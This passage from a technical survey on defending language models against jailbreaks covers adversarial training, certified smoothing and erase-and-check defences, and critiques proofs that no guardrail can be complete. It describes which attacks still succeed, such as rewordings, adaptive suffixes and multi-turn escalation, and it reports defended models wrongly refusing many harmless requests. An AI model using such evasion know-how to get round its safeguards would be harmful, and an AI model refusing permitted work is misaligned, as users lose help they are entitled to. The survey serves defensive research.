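When M_test is larger than M_train, this proof covers attacks outside the training set, so it is an exception to the premise that nothing bounds a model's behaviour there. The proof depends on strong assumptions about the data and the attacker, which the min-max method does not supply by itself. It also assumes that the longer attack is of the same kind as the shorter one, so it does not cover an attacker who rewrites the request.

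Fu and colleagues also trained five open language models on GCG suffixes of various lengths. Attack success rates tended to rise with the same ratio, which is encouraging because the theorem does not cover these models. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment, though a 30% reduction could still leave an attack that works most of the time.

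### Hidden states and defensive prompts

Latent adversarial training, also from 2024, uses a perturbation set of changes to activations deeper inside the network, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. An early version by Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for any change that raised the training loss, and in some cases it helped remove triggers that someone had planted by poisoning the training data. A later version by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues targets specific harmful behaviour.

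The search may find activations that no text would produce, so experiments are again needed to show whether this training protects against typed attacks. Dékány and colleagues tested the released version of Llama3-8B with this training and found that at least one of their seven attacks succeeded on 40% of requests, compared with 90% for the undefended model. When they repeated the training with the public code, the attacks succeeded on 67.5% of requests.

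Robust prompt optimisation (2024) optimises a fixed piece of text included in every prompt rather than the model's parameters, so this text replaces θ in the min-max formula. Its perturbation set consists of jailbreak prompts, some from earlier attacks and some from automated searches. On Llama3-8B, Dékány and colleagues found that with this text, PAIR's success rate fell from 67.5% to 35% but GCG's rose from 47.5% to 60%. At least one attack worked on every request. The method was also among the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated.

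### MixAT

Dékány and colleagues wanted to keep the cheap embedding search but start it from prompts that resemble real jailbreaks. The perturbation set of their method, MixAT, is

> S(x) = { r + δ : r is a paraphrase of x, and δ has length at most ε }

The paraphrases come from 40 strategies for making a request more persuasive. For about half of the training batches, MixAT picks a paraphrase at random and searches the ball around its embeddings. For the rest, it searches around the plain request, because models trained mostly on paraphrases could become worse at refusing plain requests.

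The table gives results before and after training. A request counts as broken if any of the seven attacks succeeded on it. XSTest uses 250 harmless requests to test whether a model refuses too much. The MT-Bench score is out of 100.

| Model | Harmful requests broken | XSTest requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% → 15% | 98.8% → 74.0% | 61.4 → 54.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 90% → 25% | 98.0% → 40.0% | 73.3 → 55.6 |
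| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% → 15% | 99.2% → 40.4% | 85.3 → 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% → 7.5% | 98.8% → 47.2% | 85.4 → 70.3 |

Dékány and colleagues also report 12.5% for Zephyr-7B, a difference of one request out of 40. When the same four models were trained with CAT, attacks succeeded on between 67.5% and 92.5% of requests. CAT's XSTest scores were higher than MixAT's on Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B and lower on the other two.

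Some of this improvement generalises to new attacks. MixAT trained on the persuasive paraphrases, so its success against them is weak evidence of generalisation. But it did not train on PAIR or GCG. PAIR's success rate fell to between 0% and 7.5%, and GCG's fell from 47.5–85% to 5–22.5%. When Dékány and colleagues included GCG suffixes in 10% of the training examples, GCG's success rate fell to 2.5% on the three models they tried, but the estimated cost of training Zephyr-7B rose from about $11 to $80.

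How the two sets are combined also matters. Dékány and colleagues trained other models on the union of the sets, with paraphrases in some batches and balls around the plain request in others. MixAT instead searches around a paraphrase, which reaches inputs that neither set contains. Attacks succeeded on 15% of requests to Zephyr-7B and 25% to Llama3-8B with MixAT, compared with 22.5% and 37.5% with the union.

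The defence causes many wrongful refusals. After training, Llama3-8B refused 60% of the harmless XSTest requests, although its MMLU score fell only from 60.8% to 59.1%. Developers who looked only at exam scores would conclude that the defence did little harm. Refusing more often also lowers attack success rates by itself, so attack success rates and wrongful refusal rates are hard to interpret separately.

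Dékány and colleagues trained a small add-on to the network and could scale its effect up or down, which let them adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness after training. As they scaled it up, fewer attacks succeeded but the model became less useful, and beyond the add-on's normal strength the model refused far too much.

### Rewordings and the coverage of the training data

CAT and MixAT both learn from a limited set of harmful requests. Hu and colleagues attribute to this limitation the fact that adversarially trained models still comply with requests in the past tense or in another language. They take these two examples from studies from 2023 and 2024, which predate some of the defences. In their own experiments, they found a similar weakness using a different source of natural prompts.

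Successful adversarial prompts can work in two ways. A GCG suffix usually exploits the peculiarities of one model and works less well on others. A harmful request rephrased in the past tense is ordinary language that could easily precede a harmful answer in real text, so many models that learned from similar text are likely to respond to it. Adversarial training that searches the embedding space around a fixed request deals with the model's peculiarities, but it does little for natural requests that are missing from the training data.

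Distributional Adversarial Training uses a text generator that can work backwards from an answer to prompts that might have led to it. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, the generator produced 1,000 prompts, and the 16 that drew the most harmful responses from the model were kept. Training then ran a CAT search around each prompt, with the radius of the ball set to infinity, so only the number of steps limited the search. Formally, the perturbation set then contains every possible shift of the embeddings, but in practice the model trains only on those the search reaches. This may work well as training, but it leaves no meaningful set for a guarantee to cover.

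The tests of Llama3-8B used 100 behaviours from JailbreakBench. The table gives the share of behaviours on which each attack succeeded. "Random edits" tries many random variations of a request, and "Generated" uses prompts from a text generator. "Any attack" also includes asking directly.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random edits | Generated | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
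| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit Breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Distributional | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

After distributional training, the share of behaviours that any attack could elicit from Qwen2.5-14B fell from 100% to 18%, whereas CAT left it at 93% and MixAT with GCG at 75%. The model's MMLU score fell from 78.9% to 77.3%, while that of Llama3-8B barely changed. But Qwen2.5-14B answered only 46.4% of the XSTest requests, down from 74.8%. The XSTest figures of Hu and colleagues are not comparable with those of Dékány and colleagues, who recorded 98% for the same undefended Llama3-8B. The high figure for Circuit Breakers is not comparable either, because that defence used XSTest in training.

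These results show how incomplete the earlier tests were. MixAT had looked strong against seven attacks, but the generated prompts succeeded against it on about three-quarters of behaviours. The results are less convincing as evidence that the new method generalises. It is clearly better than the others only against generated prompts, and Hu and colleagues used the same technique to produce both its training prompts and that attack. The model did learn more than a list of prompts, since the test behaviours came from another benchmark.

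When Hu and colleagues trained on the generated prompts without the embedding search, those prompts succeeded on only 23% of behaviours, but random edits succeeded on 88%. With CAT alone, the generated prompts succeeded more often than the random edits. Each half of the method seems to protect mainly against attacks that resemble its training inputs, and the combination does well because it covers both kinds.

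Their diagnosis still has good support. Increasing the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 reduced the success rate of the generated-prompt attack from 54% to 22%, with little change in the XSTest score. Prompt quality also mattered, since training on the 16 least effective prompts for each behaviour gave worse protection than training on a single effective one.

Older methods do protect against some rewordings. When Xhonneux and colleagues rephrased their harmful requests politely, CAT reduced the share that Mistral-7B answered from 42.5% to 15%, and the share that Zephyr-7B answered from 52.5% to zero. But CAPO raised the share for Gemma from 5% to 10%. The researchers noticed that the automated judge had marked several harmful answers as safe, so the true shares may be higher.

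A translated request also lies outside the small ball around the original, so one could equally call this a gap in the perturbation set. Hu and colleagues blame the data, which suggests collecting or generating more kinds of request as a remedy. This works only for wordings that the generator produces, and an attacker can look for one that it rarely or never produces.

### Giving hard examples more weight

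Another approach is to get more out of the examples a developer already has. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, start from the fact that CAT, CAPO and MixAT all average the loss over their training examples. A few requests on which the model is still very vulnerable may hardly affect the average. Their method, WARDEN, keeps the perturbation set of whichever method it builds on and adds an uncertainty set for the weights of the examples:

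> min over θ of max over Q of E_Q[ L ], where KL(Q‖P) ≤ r

P gives every training example the same weight, Q is any other assignment of weights, and L is the loss under attack. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q is from P, and r limits that distance. The worst Q gives each example a weight proportional to e^(L/τ), where τ depends on r. Zhang and colleagues also add a small penalty for moving away from P, which keeps the calculation stable.

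Suppose two examples have losses of 1 and 3. With τ = 10, their weights are 45% and 55%, close to an ordinary average. With τ = 1, they are 12% and 88%, and training concentrates on the harder example. Too much concentration seems harmful. On Mistral-7B, results were best with r at about 0.1, and larger values made attacks more successful again.

Zhang and colleagues averaged the success rates of four kinds of attack: direct requests, jailbreaks written by people, AutoDAN and GCG. For Mistral-7B with CAPO, WARDEN reduced the average from 44.1% to 20.6%, and the model still answered 95% of harmless requests. For Zephyr-7B with CAPO, it reduced the average from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. One version of WARDEN reduced the average for Llama3-8B with CAT from 6.25% to zero, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 100% to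 65%. The tests did not include PAIR or generated prompts, the kinds of attack against which CAT had performed worst.

WARDEN cannot fill the gaps that Hu and colleagues identified. The divergence is infinite if Q gives any weight to an example that P leaves out, so the worst case can include only examples the developer already has. If the data contain no past-tense requests, no permitted reweighting will add any. Zhang and colleagues themselves caution that putting more weight on hard examples does not guarantee robustness against substantially different attacks.

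## Certified defences for language models

The success rates measured on adversarially trained language models hold only for the attacks researchers tried. A certificate rules out every attack in a stated set, including ones nobody has invented yet. For language models, it usually covers a filter's classification of the prompt, not the content of the model's answer. Some of the proofs also rely on assumptions about how attacks behave.

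### Interval bounds in small classifiers

In 2019, Jia and colleagues certified their small film-review classifiers against synonym substitution by tracking the range of possible values through the network, layer by layer. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the same technique to character changes as well as synonym substitutions.

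The ranges also include combinations of values that no actual substitution produces, and this excess grows with every layer. If each layer doubled the width of the ranges, twelve layers would make them about 4,000 times wider. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried the method on BERT, a much deeper language model, and got no usable certificate. Certificates for today's language models therefore mostly use proofs that hold regardless of what happens inside the network.

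### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives a much simpler proof for attacks that add tokens to a harmful request. Its procedure, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter that labels text as harmful or safe. To protect against suffixes of up to d tokens, it runs the filter on the whole prompt, then again with the last token erased, the last two erased, and so on up to d. If the filter flags any version, the procedure treats the prompt as harmful.

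Suppose an attacker appends 15 tokens to a harmful request, and the filter wrongly passes the result. With d = 20, the procedure will at some point erase exactly those 15 tokens and run the filter on the plain request. If the filter flags the plain request, the attack fails, whatever the 15 tokens were. The certified accuracy therefore equals the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests, which developers can measure without running any attacks.

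Llama 2, acting as the filter, flagged 92% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench collection. DistilBERT, a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned for the task, flagged 100%. Its training data also included AdvBench requests, so this result is weak evidence about other kinds of harmful request.

The same proof works for tokens added anywhere in the prompt, provided that the procedure tries every possible deletion. The number of deletions grows quickly with the attacker's freedom. For a prompt that is 100 tokens long when it arrives, the procedure has to run the filter this many times:

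| Where the attacker adds tokens | Maximum added | Filter runs |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | 3 | 166,751 |
| Scattered anywhere | 20 | about 7 × 10^20 |

A faster version checks a random 30% of the deletions and still detects more than 90% of GCG attacks, but it has no certificate because it may skip the deletion that removes the adversarial text.

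Each extra run also adds a chance of flagging a harmless prompt. With suffixes of up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check passed 97% of safe prompts when Llama 2 was the filter and 98% when DistilBERT was. Kumar and colleagues had generated these safe prompts themselves. In a later comparison, reported in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that erase-and-check reduced Vicuna's accuracy on an instruction-following test from 38.1% to 19.3%.

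A better filter would not remove all of these errors. If the filter correctly flags a pupil's request to the homework tutor, erase-and-check must also refuse a parent whose message begins by quoting it, because erasing the rest of her message leaves only the pupil's words. The certificate guarantees a refusal for any suffix, including one that makes the request harmless.

Erase-and-check gives no guarantee when the attacker rewords the request, because deleting tokens will not recover the plain version. The filter has to recognise the reworded request as harmful. In experiments by Lin and colleagues on Vicuna with erase-and-check, PAIR, which rewrites requests, succeeded on 6% of requests, and AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines several jailbreak strategies, succeeded on 37%.

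### SmoothLLM and fragile suffixes

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts randomised smoothing, in which an image classifier labels many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. It builds on the finding that randomly changing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and has the language model answer them all. A judge decides which answers are jailbreaks, and the system returns an answer that agrees with the majority. This requires no retraining and no access to the model's parameters.

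The certificate for images starts from votes that the system has counted and holds for any classifier. The one for SmoothLLM starts from an assumption about the attack. It calls a suffix k-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters have changed, and works otherwise. Suppose the prompt has m characters, m_S of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes M characters in each copy. The probability that the attack fails on one copy is then

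> α = Σ C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M), for i from k to the smaller of M and m_S

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and each term is the probability that exactly i changes hit the suffix. If N is odd, the probability that the attack fails on most of the N copies is

> Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N − t), for t from (N + 1)/2 to N

If a 120-character prompt includes a 20-character adversarial suffix and SmoothLLM changes 12 characters in each copy, an average of two changes hit the suffix. The probability that none does is about 0.10, and the probability that exactly one does is about 0.27, which leaves 0.63 for two or more. If two changes to the suffix are enough to make the attack fail (k = 2), each copy is safe with probability 0.63, and a majority of 11 copies is safe with probability 0.82. More copies would bring the second probability closer to 1.

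If the attacker has found a suffix that fails only after three changes, the probability that a single copy is safe falls to 0.32, and the probability that a majority of 11 copies is safe falls to 0.10. Adding more copies would lower the second probability further, because voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely. The operator cannot know which case applies, since k depends on a suffix that the attacker writes and the operator has never tested. The attacker may also use no suffix at all, and a jailbreak in ordinary prose can remain readable with a few typing errors.

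The measured results are consistent with this. Lin and colleagues found that SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate against Vicuna from 95.2% to 8.6%, but reduced PAIR's only from 98% to 52%. When PAIR could adapt to the defence, it succeeded on 60% of requests. The SmoothLLM paper also reports resistance to adaptive GCG attacks, which is good evidence about GCG but doesn't show that the assumption holds for other attacks.

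Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it did not hold. The attacks' success rate fell gradually as more characters changed and did not reach zero. They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k characters of the suffix have changed. This weaker assumption multiplies the lower bound on α by 1 − ε. In the example, ε = 0.05 reduces the protection from 0.63 to 0.60 for a single copy and from 0.82 to 0.75 for the majority.

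But 0.05 may be too optimistic for k = 2. For GCG on Llama 2, Kumarappan and Mehrotra fitted the attack's success rate after i changes as 0.292 · e^(−0.376i) + 0.013, which gives about 15% after two changes. With ε = 0.15, the probability that the majority is safe is only about 0.60. On the same curve, the success rate falls below 5% only after six changes, and only about 0.5% of copies have six or more changes in the 20-character suffix. In their own example, a 100-character suffix receives ten changes on average, and ten copies are enough for 95% protection.

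The new assumption is more realistic, but ε still has to be estimated from experiments with known attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also exclude an attacker who adapts the suffix to the random copies. The result is best understood as a forecast of how well SmoothLLM will do against attacks like those already measured. A new type of attack would need its own estimate.

### Lower bounds without assumptions about the attack

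Chen and colleagues return to the approach used for images, in which the proof covers every attack in the set. They make many noisy copies of the prompt, run a harmfulness detector on each, and average its outputs, with 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. Let p_A be this average for an unaltered harmful prompt.

In the simplest version, the noise hides each token with probability β. Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens. If the noise happens to hide all d of them, which it does with probability β^d, the detector sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. At worst, the attack fools it on every other copy. The average for the altered prompt is therefore at least

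> p_A − (1 − β^d)

If β = 0.1 and the detector flags every noisy copy of the original, p_A is 1 and the guaranteed average is 0.1 after one replaced token, 0.01 after two and 0.0001 after four. A majority vote needs an average of 0.5, so it could not certify even one replaced token. Chen and colleagues instead set the threshold at 0.000046, so the system treats a prompt as harmful if the detector flags more than about one noisy copy in 22,000.

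Such a sensitive alarm could easily go off for harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by testing it on harmless prompts, but they say this does not independently establish the false-alarm rate. When they raised the threshold to 0.1 in six of their configurations, the average number of certified tokens fell to zero. Certification also takes a lot of computation, since they ran the detector a million times for each harmful prompt.

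With GPT-4o as the detector, the certificate covered an average of 2.02 replaced tokens anywhere in the prompt. This is small, but a better proof could add little, because changing a few words can make a harmful request harmless, and a good detector should then stop flagging it. Chen and colleagues estimated from their own reading of the requests that even an ideal detector could keep the same verdict for only 2.12 replaced tokens on average.

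In a separate experiment on suffixes, with Llama-3-8B as the detector, Chen and colleagues fixed the first ten tokens of the request, added padding at the end, and let the attacker replace tokens anywhere after the first ten. The certificate covered an average of 6.41 replacements in that region, which is not the same as withstanding a suffix of that length. The suffix attacks in their other experiments appended 20 tokens.

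They also applied their method to the kind of character noise that SmoothLLM uses. Without the assumption that suffixes are fragile, the certificate covered an average of 3.84 changed characters with GPT-4o and 5.26 in the suffix experiment, fewer than the 20 characters that the attacker in the worked example controls.

Defences without randomness showed almost no measured robustness when the attacker optimised suffixes against the complete defended system. They had looked much stronger when the attacker optimised against the undefended model instead. For example, Llama-3-8B with a filter for improbable text refused all 50 harmful requests under the weaker attack and none under the stronger one. A program scored the answers by looking for typical refusal phrases, so it counted any other answer as a successful attack, even a useless one.

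The near-zero figures mean that if a company publishes its model and its defence, a determined attacker can probably find a working suffix for almost any request. A company that keeps both secret may do much better in practice, but it cannot prove this. The two-token certificate holds against every attacker, whatever they know, at the stated statistical confidence. However, rewording a request usually changes more than two tokens, and the certificate does not cover such changes.

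A very large certificate can be worse than a small one. If the noise in the suffix experiment hides every token after the first ten, the certified number becomes infinite, because nothing the attacker writes there can affect the detector. But the detector then gives the same verdict on all prompts that share their first ten tokens.

### Certified semantic smoothing

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report much larger certificates. Their method hides randomly selected user tokens, leaves the application's instructions intact, and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse. They also fine-tune the model to recognise harmful requests from the visible fragments. The certified set contains every prompt in which the attacker has replaced up to r of the user's tokens. They also mention insertions and deletions in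 their threat model, but the proof covers only replacements because it compares two prompts position by position.

With 70% of the tokens visible, GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the reported certificate covered an average of 14.6 replaced tokens. Cheng and colleagues call the certificate deterministic, although it relies on random samples and holds with 99.9% confidence.

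A more serious problem is that the theorem does not match its proof. Let ρ be the probability that a copy shows none of the replaced tokens. The replacements can lower the share of votes for refusal by at most 1 − ρ and raise the share for compliance by at most the same amount. The proof therefore shows that refusal is sure to keep its majority if its lead is greater than 2(1 − ρ). The theorem requires a lead of only 1 − 2ρ, which is smaller by exactly 1.

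If 70% of the tokens are visible and the attacker replaces one, ρ is 0.3. The theorem then requires a lead of 0.4, which a good model can easily achieve, but the proof requires a lead of 1.4. A lead cannot exceed 1, so the proof does not certify even one replaced token at this setting. The reported average is too high even under the theorem's mistaken condition, which could certify at most seven tokens with the 100,000 samples that Cheng and colleagues used.

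A valid certificate of this kind needs ρ to be greater than one half, so less than half of the text can be visible to the model. The certificate could cover one replaced token with 30% of the tokens visible, and at most six with 10% visible. Cheng and colleagues measured how hiding tokens affects accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The model scored 67.9% with 70% of the tokens visible, 56.1% with 30% and 34.2% with 10%. Random guessing would score 25%.

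The low attack success rates are experimental results and do not depend on the theorem. The method may well be a useful defence, but a better attack could succeed more often.

### Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing

SmoothLLM's random character changes also make harmless prompts harder to understand. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaced them with changes that preserve the meaning, such as paraphrases. Lin and colleagues combined the two ideas. Their system randomly changes characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then repairs the copy by correcting, translating, summarising or paraphrasing it. The model answers the repaired copies, and a majority vote over the answers determines whether the system refuses.

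Their theorem says that the majority will refuse with probability at least 1 − ε if each of the N copies leads to a refusal with probability

> α ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / (2N) )

Under the bound, α must be at least 0.89 for 10 copies to give a 95% chance of refusal. Lin and colleagues describe the bound as tight, but an exact calculation shows that an α of about 0.70 is enough if a tie counts as a refusal, as it does in their system.

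The theorem is correct, but it is a general fact about voting that applies equally to tosses of a biased coin. It doesn't identify a set of prompts for which the model refuses 89% of the copies. To connect the formula to real prompts, Lin and colleagues assume that the chance of refusal rises at least in proportion to the amount of damage. Like SmoothLLM's, this is an assumption about how attacks behave, and an attacker can try to write a prompt for which it is false. The theorem therefore proves much less than the "guaranteed" in the title implies.

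The experiments are better evidence for the method. The table shows results for its best version on Vicuna against an adaptive form of the PAIR attack.

| Defence | PAIR success rate | Instruction-following accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 60% | 19.8% |
| Erase-and-check | 12% | 19.3% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 22% | 36.7% |

The undefended model had an accuracy of 38.1%, so disrupt-and-rectify smoothing gave substantial protection with little loss of accuracy. On GPT-3.5-turbo, adaptive PAIR still succeeded on 16% of requests. An operator might reasonably choose this defence over erase-and-check, but the reason would be its measured performance.

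### Certificates for whole conversations

An attacker who can send several messages has several chances. If a system stays safe in each turn with probability at least p against any permitted attack, it stays safe for k turns with probability at least p^k. With p = 0.95, this bound is 0.60 after ten turns and 0.36 after twenty. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on it.

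One proposal is to group similar conversation states into clusters and calculate separate safety probabilities for staying in a cluster and for moving to another. In an example with 20 turns and three such moves, this gives a lower bound of 0.24 on the probability that the whole conversation is safe, compared with 0.12 from multiplying a single per-turn probability across all the turns. The improvement depends on the conversation making few moves between clusters, which an attacker can influence.

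Liu and colleagues' other idea, safety persistence, does not improve the bound. It uses the probability β that after the next turn the conversation is still safe and has kept most of its distance from unsafe states. They argue that β^k is a better bound than p^k when β is greater than p. But β cannot be greater than p, because it is the probability of meeting all the conditions for p and an additional one. For Llama 2, they estimated β as 0.79 and p as 0.78, a difference that presumably comes from estimation error.

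In the main experiments by Liu and colleagues, each of the attacker's messages may differ from a reference message by up to five characters. They state plainly that the formal guarantee does not cover Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and escalates over several turns. The reported numbers are also less certain than the word "certified" suggests. The theory requires the lowest safety probability over all states and permitted messages, but they estimated it from 100 random samples per cluster, which could easily miss the worst case.

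For GPT-4o, the reported lower bound on the probability that a conversation stays safe was 0.55 after five turns and 0.32 after ten. For Llama 2, it fell from 0.36 after five turns to 0.02 after twenty. In the experiments, GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of five-turn conversations under the Crescendo attack, which is above the bound, although the bound does not cover that attack. Even if the estimates are right, a bound of 0.55 allows nearly half of five-turn conversations to become unsafe when the attacker changes no more than five characters per message.

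## Arguments that no defence can be complete

The certificates for language models cover only small sets of changes, but this does not show that larger sets cannot be certified. Several authors have tried to prove the stronger claim that any defence with finite rules, or any defence of some broad kind, must leave at least one successful attack. If that held for all defences, no perturbation set, however large, could give a complete guarantee.

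### A proof based on Gödel and Chaitin

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) applies Gödel's incompleteness theorem to guardrails, the rules and filters that block unacceptable prompts. Vassilev works at NIST, the US standards institute, and IEEE Security & Privacy published the article in May 2026. In June, NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* presented the article as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts. The trade press repeated the claim, for example in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

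Gödel showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every mathematical truth. In 1974 Gregory Chaitin gave a version based on the complexity of strings. A string's complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A very short program can output a million zeros, but the results of a million random coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself. Chaitin proved that a fixed proof system cannot show that any particular string has complexity above some large number n, although almost all very long strings do.

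Vassilev's proof has the same structure:

1. Let Γ be the set of prompts that a policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". It is infinite, because anyone can lengthen an unacceptable prompt with irrelevant text.
2. For a prompt x in Γ, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so T is true for infinitely many members of Γ.
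3. Suppose a checker could verify T whenever it is true. Write a program that goes through the members of Γ and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of T for some x, and then outputs that x.
4. The program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. When n is large, the program is shorter than n bits, yet it outputs an x that no such program can output.
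5. This is a contradiction, so there are true statements T that the checker cannot verify.

If the fixed part has 10,000 bits and n is a million, the program has about 10,020 bits. It would output a string that supposedly requires more than a million bits.

Chaitin's theorem is settled, and *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (Coquand, 2026) reports a version that a computer has checked line by line. But Vassilev goes beyond the theorem and concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and jailbreak the system.

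### Why the proof does not reach jailbreaks

The assessment that follows is original and does not come from a published critique.

The conclusion does not follow, because T concerns the length of the programs that output x, whereas a guardrail only has to decide whether to block x. For example, a mail filter can block every message containing the word "lottery" just by looking for that word, even though there are infinitely many such messages and, for large n, nobody can prove that a particular one has complexity above n.

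Before the proof, Vassilev gives a different example of T: "x is an adversarial prompt that Π deems unacceptable", where Π is the policy. A statement of this kind that was true but unverifiable would be a problem for a guardrail, but the proof does not produce one. Every x in the proof is, by definition, a prompt the policy already blocks. The program in step 3 also needs a way to tell which prompts belong to Γ, and an operator who had one could use it as the filter.

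Perhaps Γ should mean the prompts that the policy's wording forbids, some of which a real filter misses. Vassilev lists many ways to exploit ambiguous language, and such attacks do get past current filters. Their success is good evidence about current filters, but the proof does not strengthen that evidence.

A system that refuses every input is also a simple counterexample. It has one rule and no jailbreak. Γ contains every string, so all five steps hold, but the conclusion is false. Any sound impossibility result must therefore require the system to be useful. Requiring it to answer a few requests is not enough, because a system that gives a fixed reply to "What are your opening hours?" and refuses everything else is also safe.

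The NIST announcement contrasts a finite set of rules with the limitless ways of hiding harmful intent. This contrast matters when the defence is a list of individual prompts, because a finite list cannot contain infinitely many. But a single rule, such as the "lottery" filter, can cover infinitely many prompts.

Real systems limit the length of a prompt, so Vassilev gives a second theorem for a finite set of prompts. In one of the proof's two cases, programs of at most n bits can output every blocked prompt, so T is false for all of those prompts. Vassilev counts this as satisfying the theorem because the checker never verifies T. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot verify, and a good checker should not verify T when it is false.

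In the other case, T is true for some blocked prompt, and the proof repeats the earlier argument for growing n. But n cannot grow indefinitely. A program can output any prompt by containing a copy of it, so T is false for every prompt once n is somewhat larger than the longest prompt. That leaves finitely many true statements T, and a checker could verify them all by storing them in a table, contrary to the theorem. The table would be impossibly large for a real context window, but the theorem is stated for any checker. Refusing everything also remains a counterexample.

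Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, credits Vassilev as an inspiration and makes the role of complexity explicit. Let x be a record of an input, an output and a policy, let P(x) mean that the output complies with the policy, and let K(x) be the Kolmogorov complexity of x. Hasan proves that a fixed, sound proof system cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" once n is large enough. The proof is correct, but it does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed system can certify every complex record that complies. Suppose a record complies exactly when it begins with a 0. Half of all records then comply, including extremely complex ones, and a fixed system can certify each of them by checking its first digit, even if it cannot prove that the record is complex.

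### Results that require usefulness

A theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1953 gives a sounder basis for an impossibility result. It shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* reproduces the proof, which is roughly this. For any program A, one can write a program B that runs A and then does something forbidden. B does the forbidden thing only if A finishes, so a perfect detector of forbidden behaviour could also tell, for every program, whether it finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

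*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to a guardrail that decides which programs an AI agent may run. It shows that no algorithm can both block every dangerous program and allow every safe one. A guardrail that refuses everything doesn't allow the safe programs, so the theorem passes the test that Vassilev's fails. But most operators don't need a guardrail that allows every safe program. They could allow only programs with an easily checked proof of safety, which would block some safe programs too.

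Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a wrapper that rewrites prompts before the model reads them. They give each prompt a danger score and call it safe if the score is below a threshold τ. They assume that similar prompts have similar scores and get similar rewrites, that the wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged, and that the space of prompts is in one piece and contains both safe and unsafe ones. A prompt on the boundary of the safe region then has a score of exactly τ, so it is not safe. Safe prompts come arbitrarily close to it, and the wrapper leaves them unchanged, so it must leave the boundary prompt unchanged too. The wrapper therefore does not make every prompt safe.

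This proof is valid, but a score of exactly τ is a very mild failure. Suppose prompts are points x on a line, each with danger score x. A wrapper that replaces every x above τ with τ meets all the assumptions, and no prompt ends up above τ. An operator who had set τ slightly below the level of real harm would be satisfied. Bhatt and colleagues also prove that a whole region can stay above τ, but only if the score rises steeply enough compared with how much the wrapper can lower it. Typed text has no points between one token and the next, and a filter that refuses prompts jumps from answering to not answering. Bhatt and colleagues state that their main results do not cover such filters, output filters or safety training.

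### A harmful component in the model

Other arguments start from the probabilities that a language model gives to its outputs. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

> P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

Suppose a language model is a weighted mixture of an ill-behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊, and let α be the weight of P₋ before the user types anything. Text that is much more likely under P₋ than under P₊ is evidence that P₋ is the source, so a prompt made of such text increases the weight of P₋. If α is about one in 500 million and each sentence of the prompt is 22,000 times as likely under P₋ as under P₊, the two components have about equal weight after two sentences, and P₋ has almost all the weight after three.

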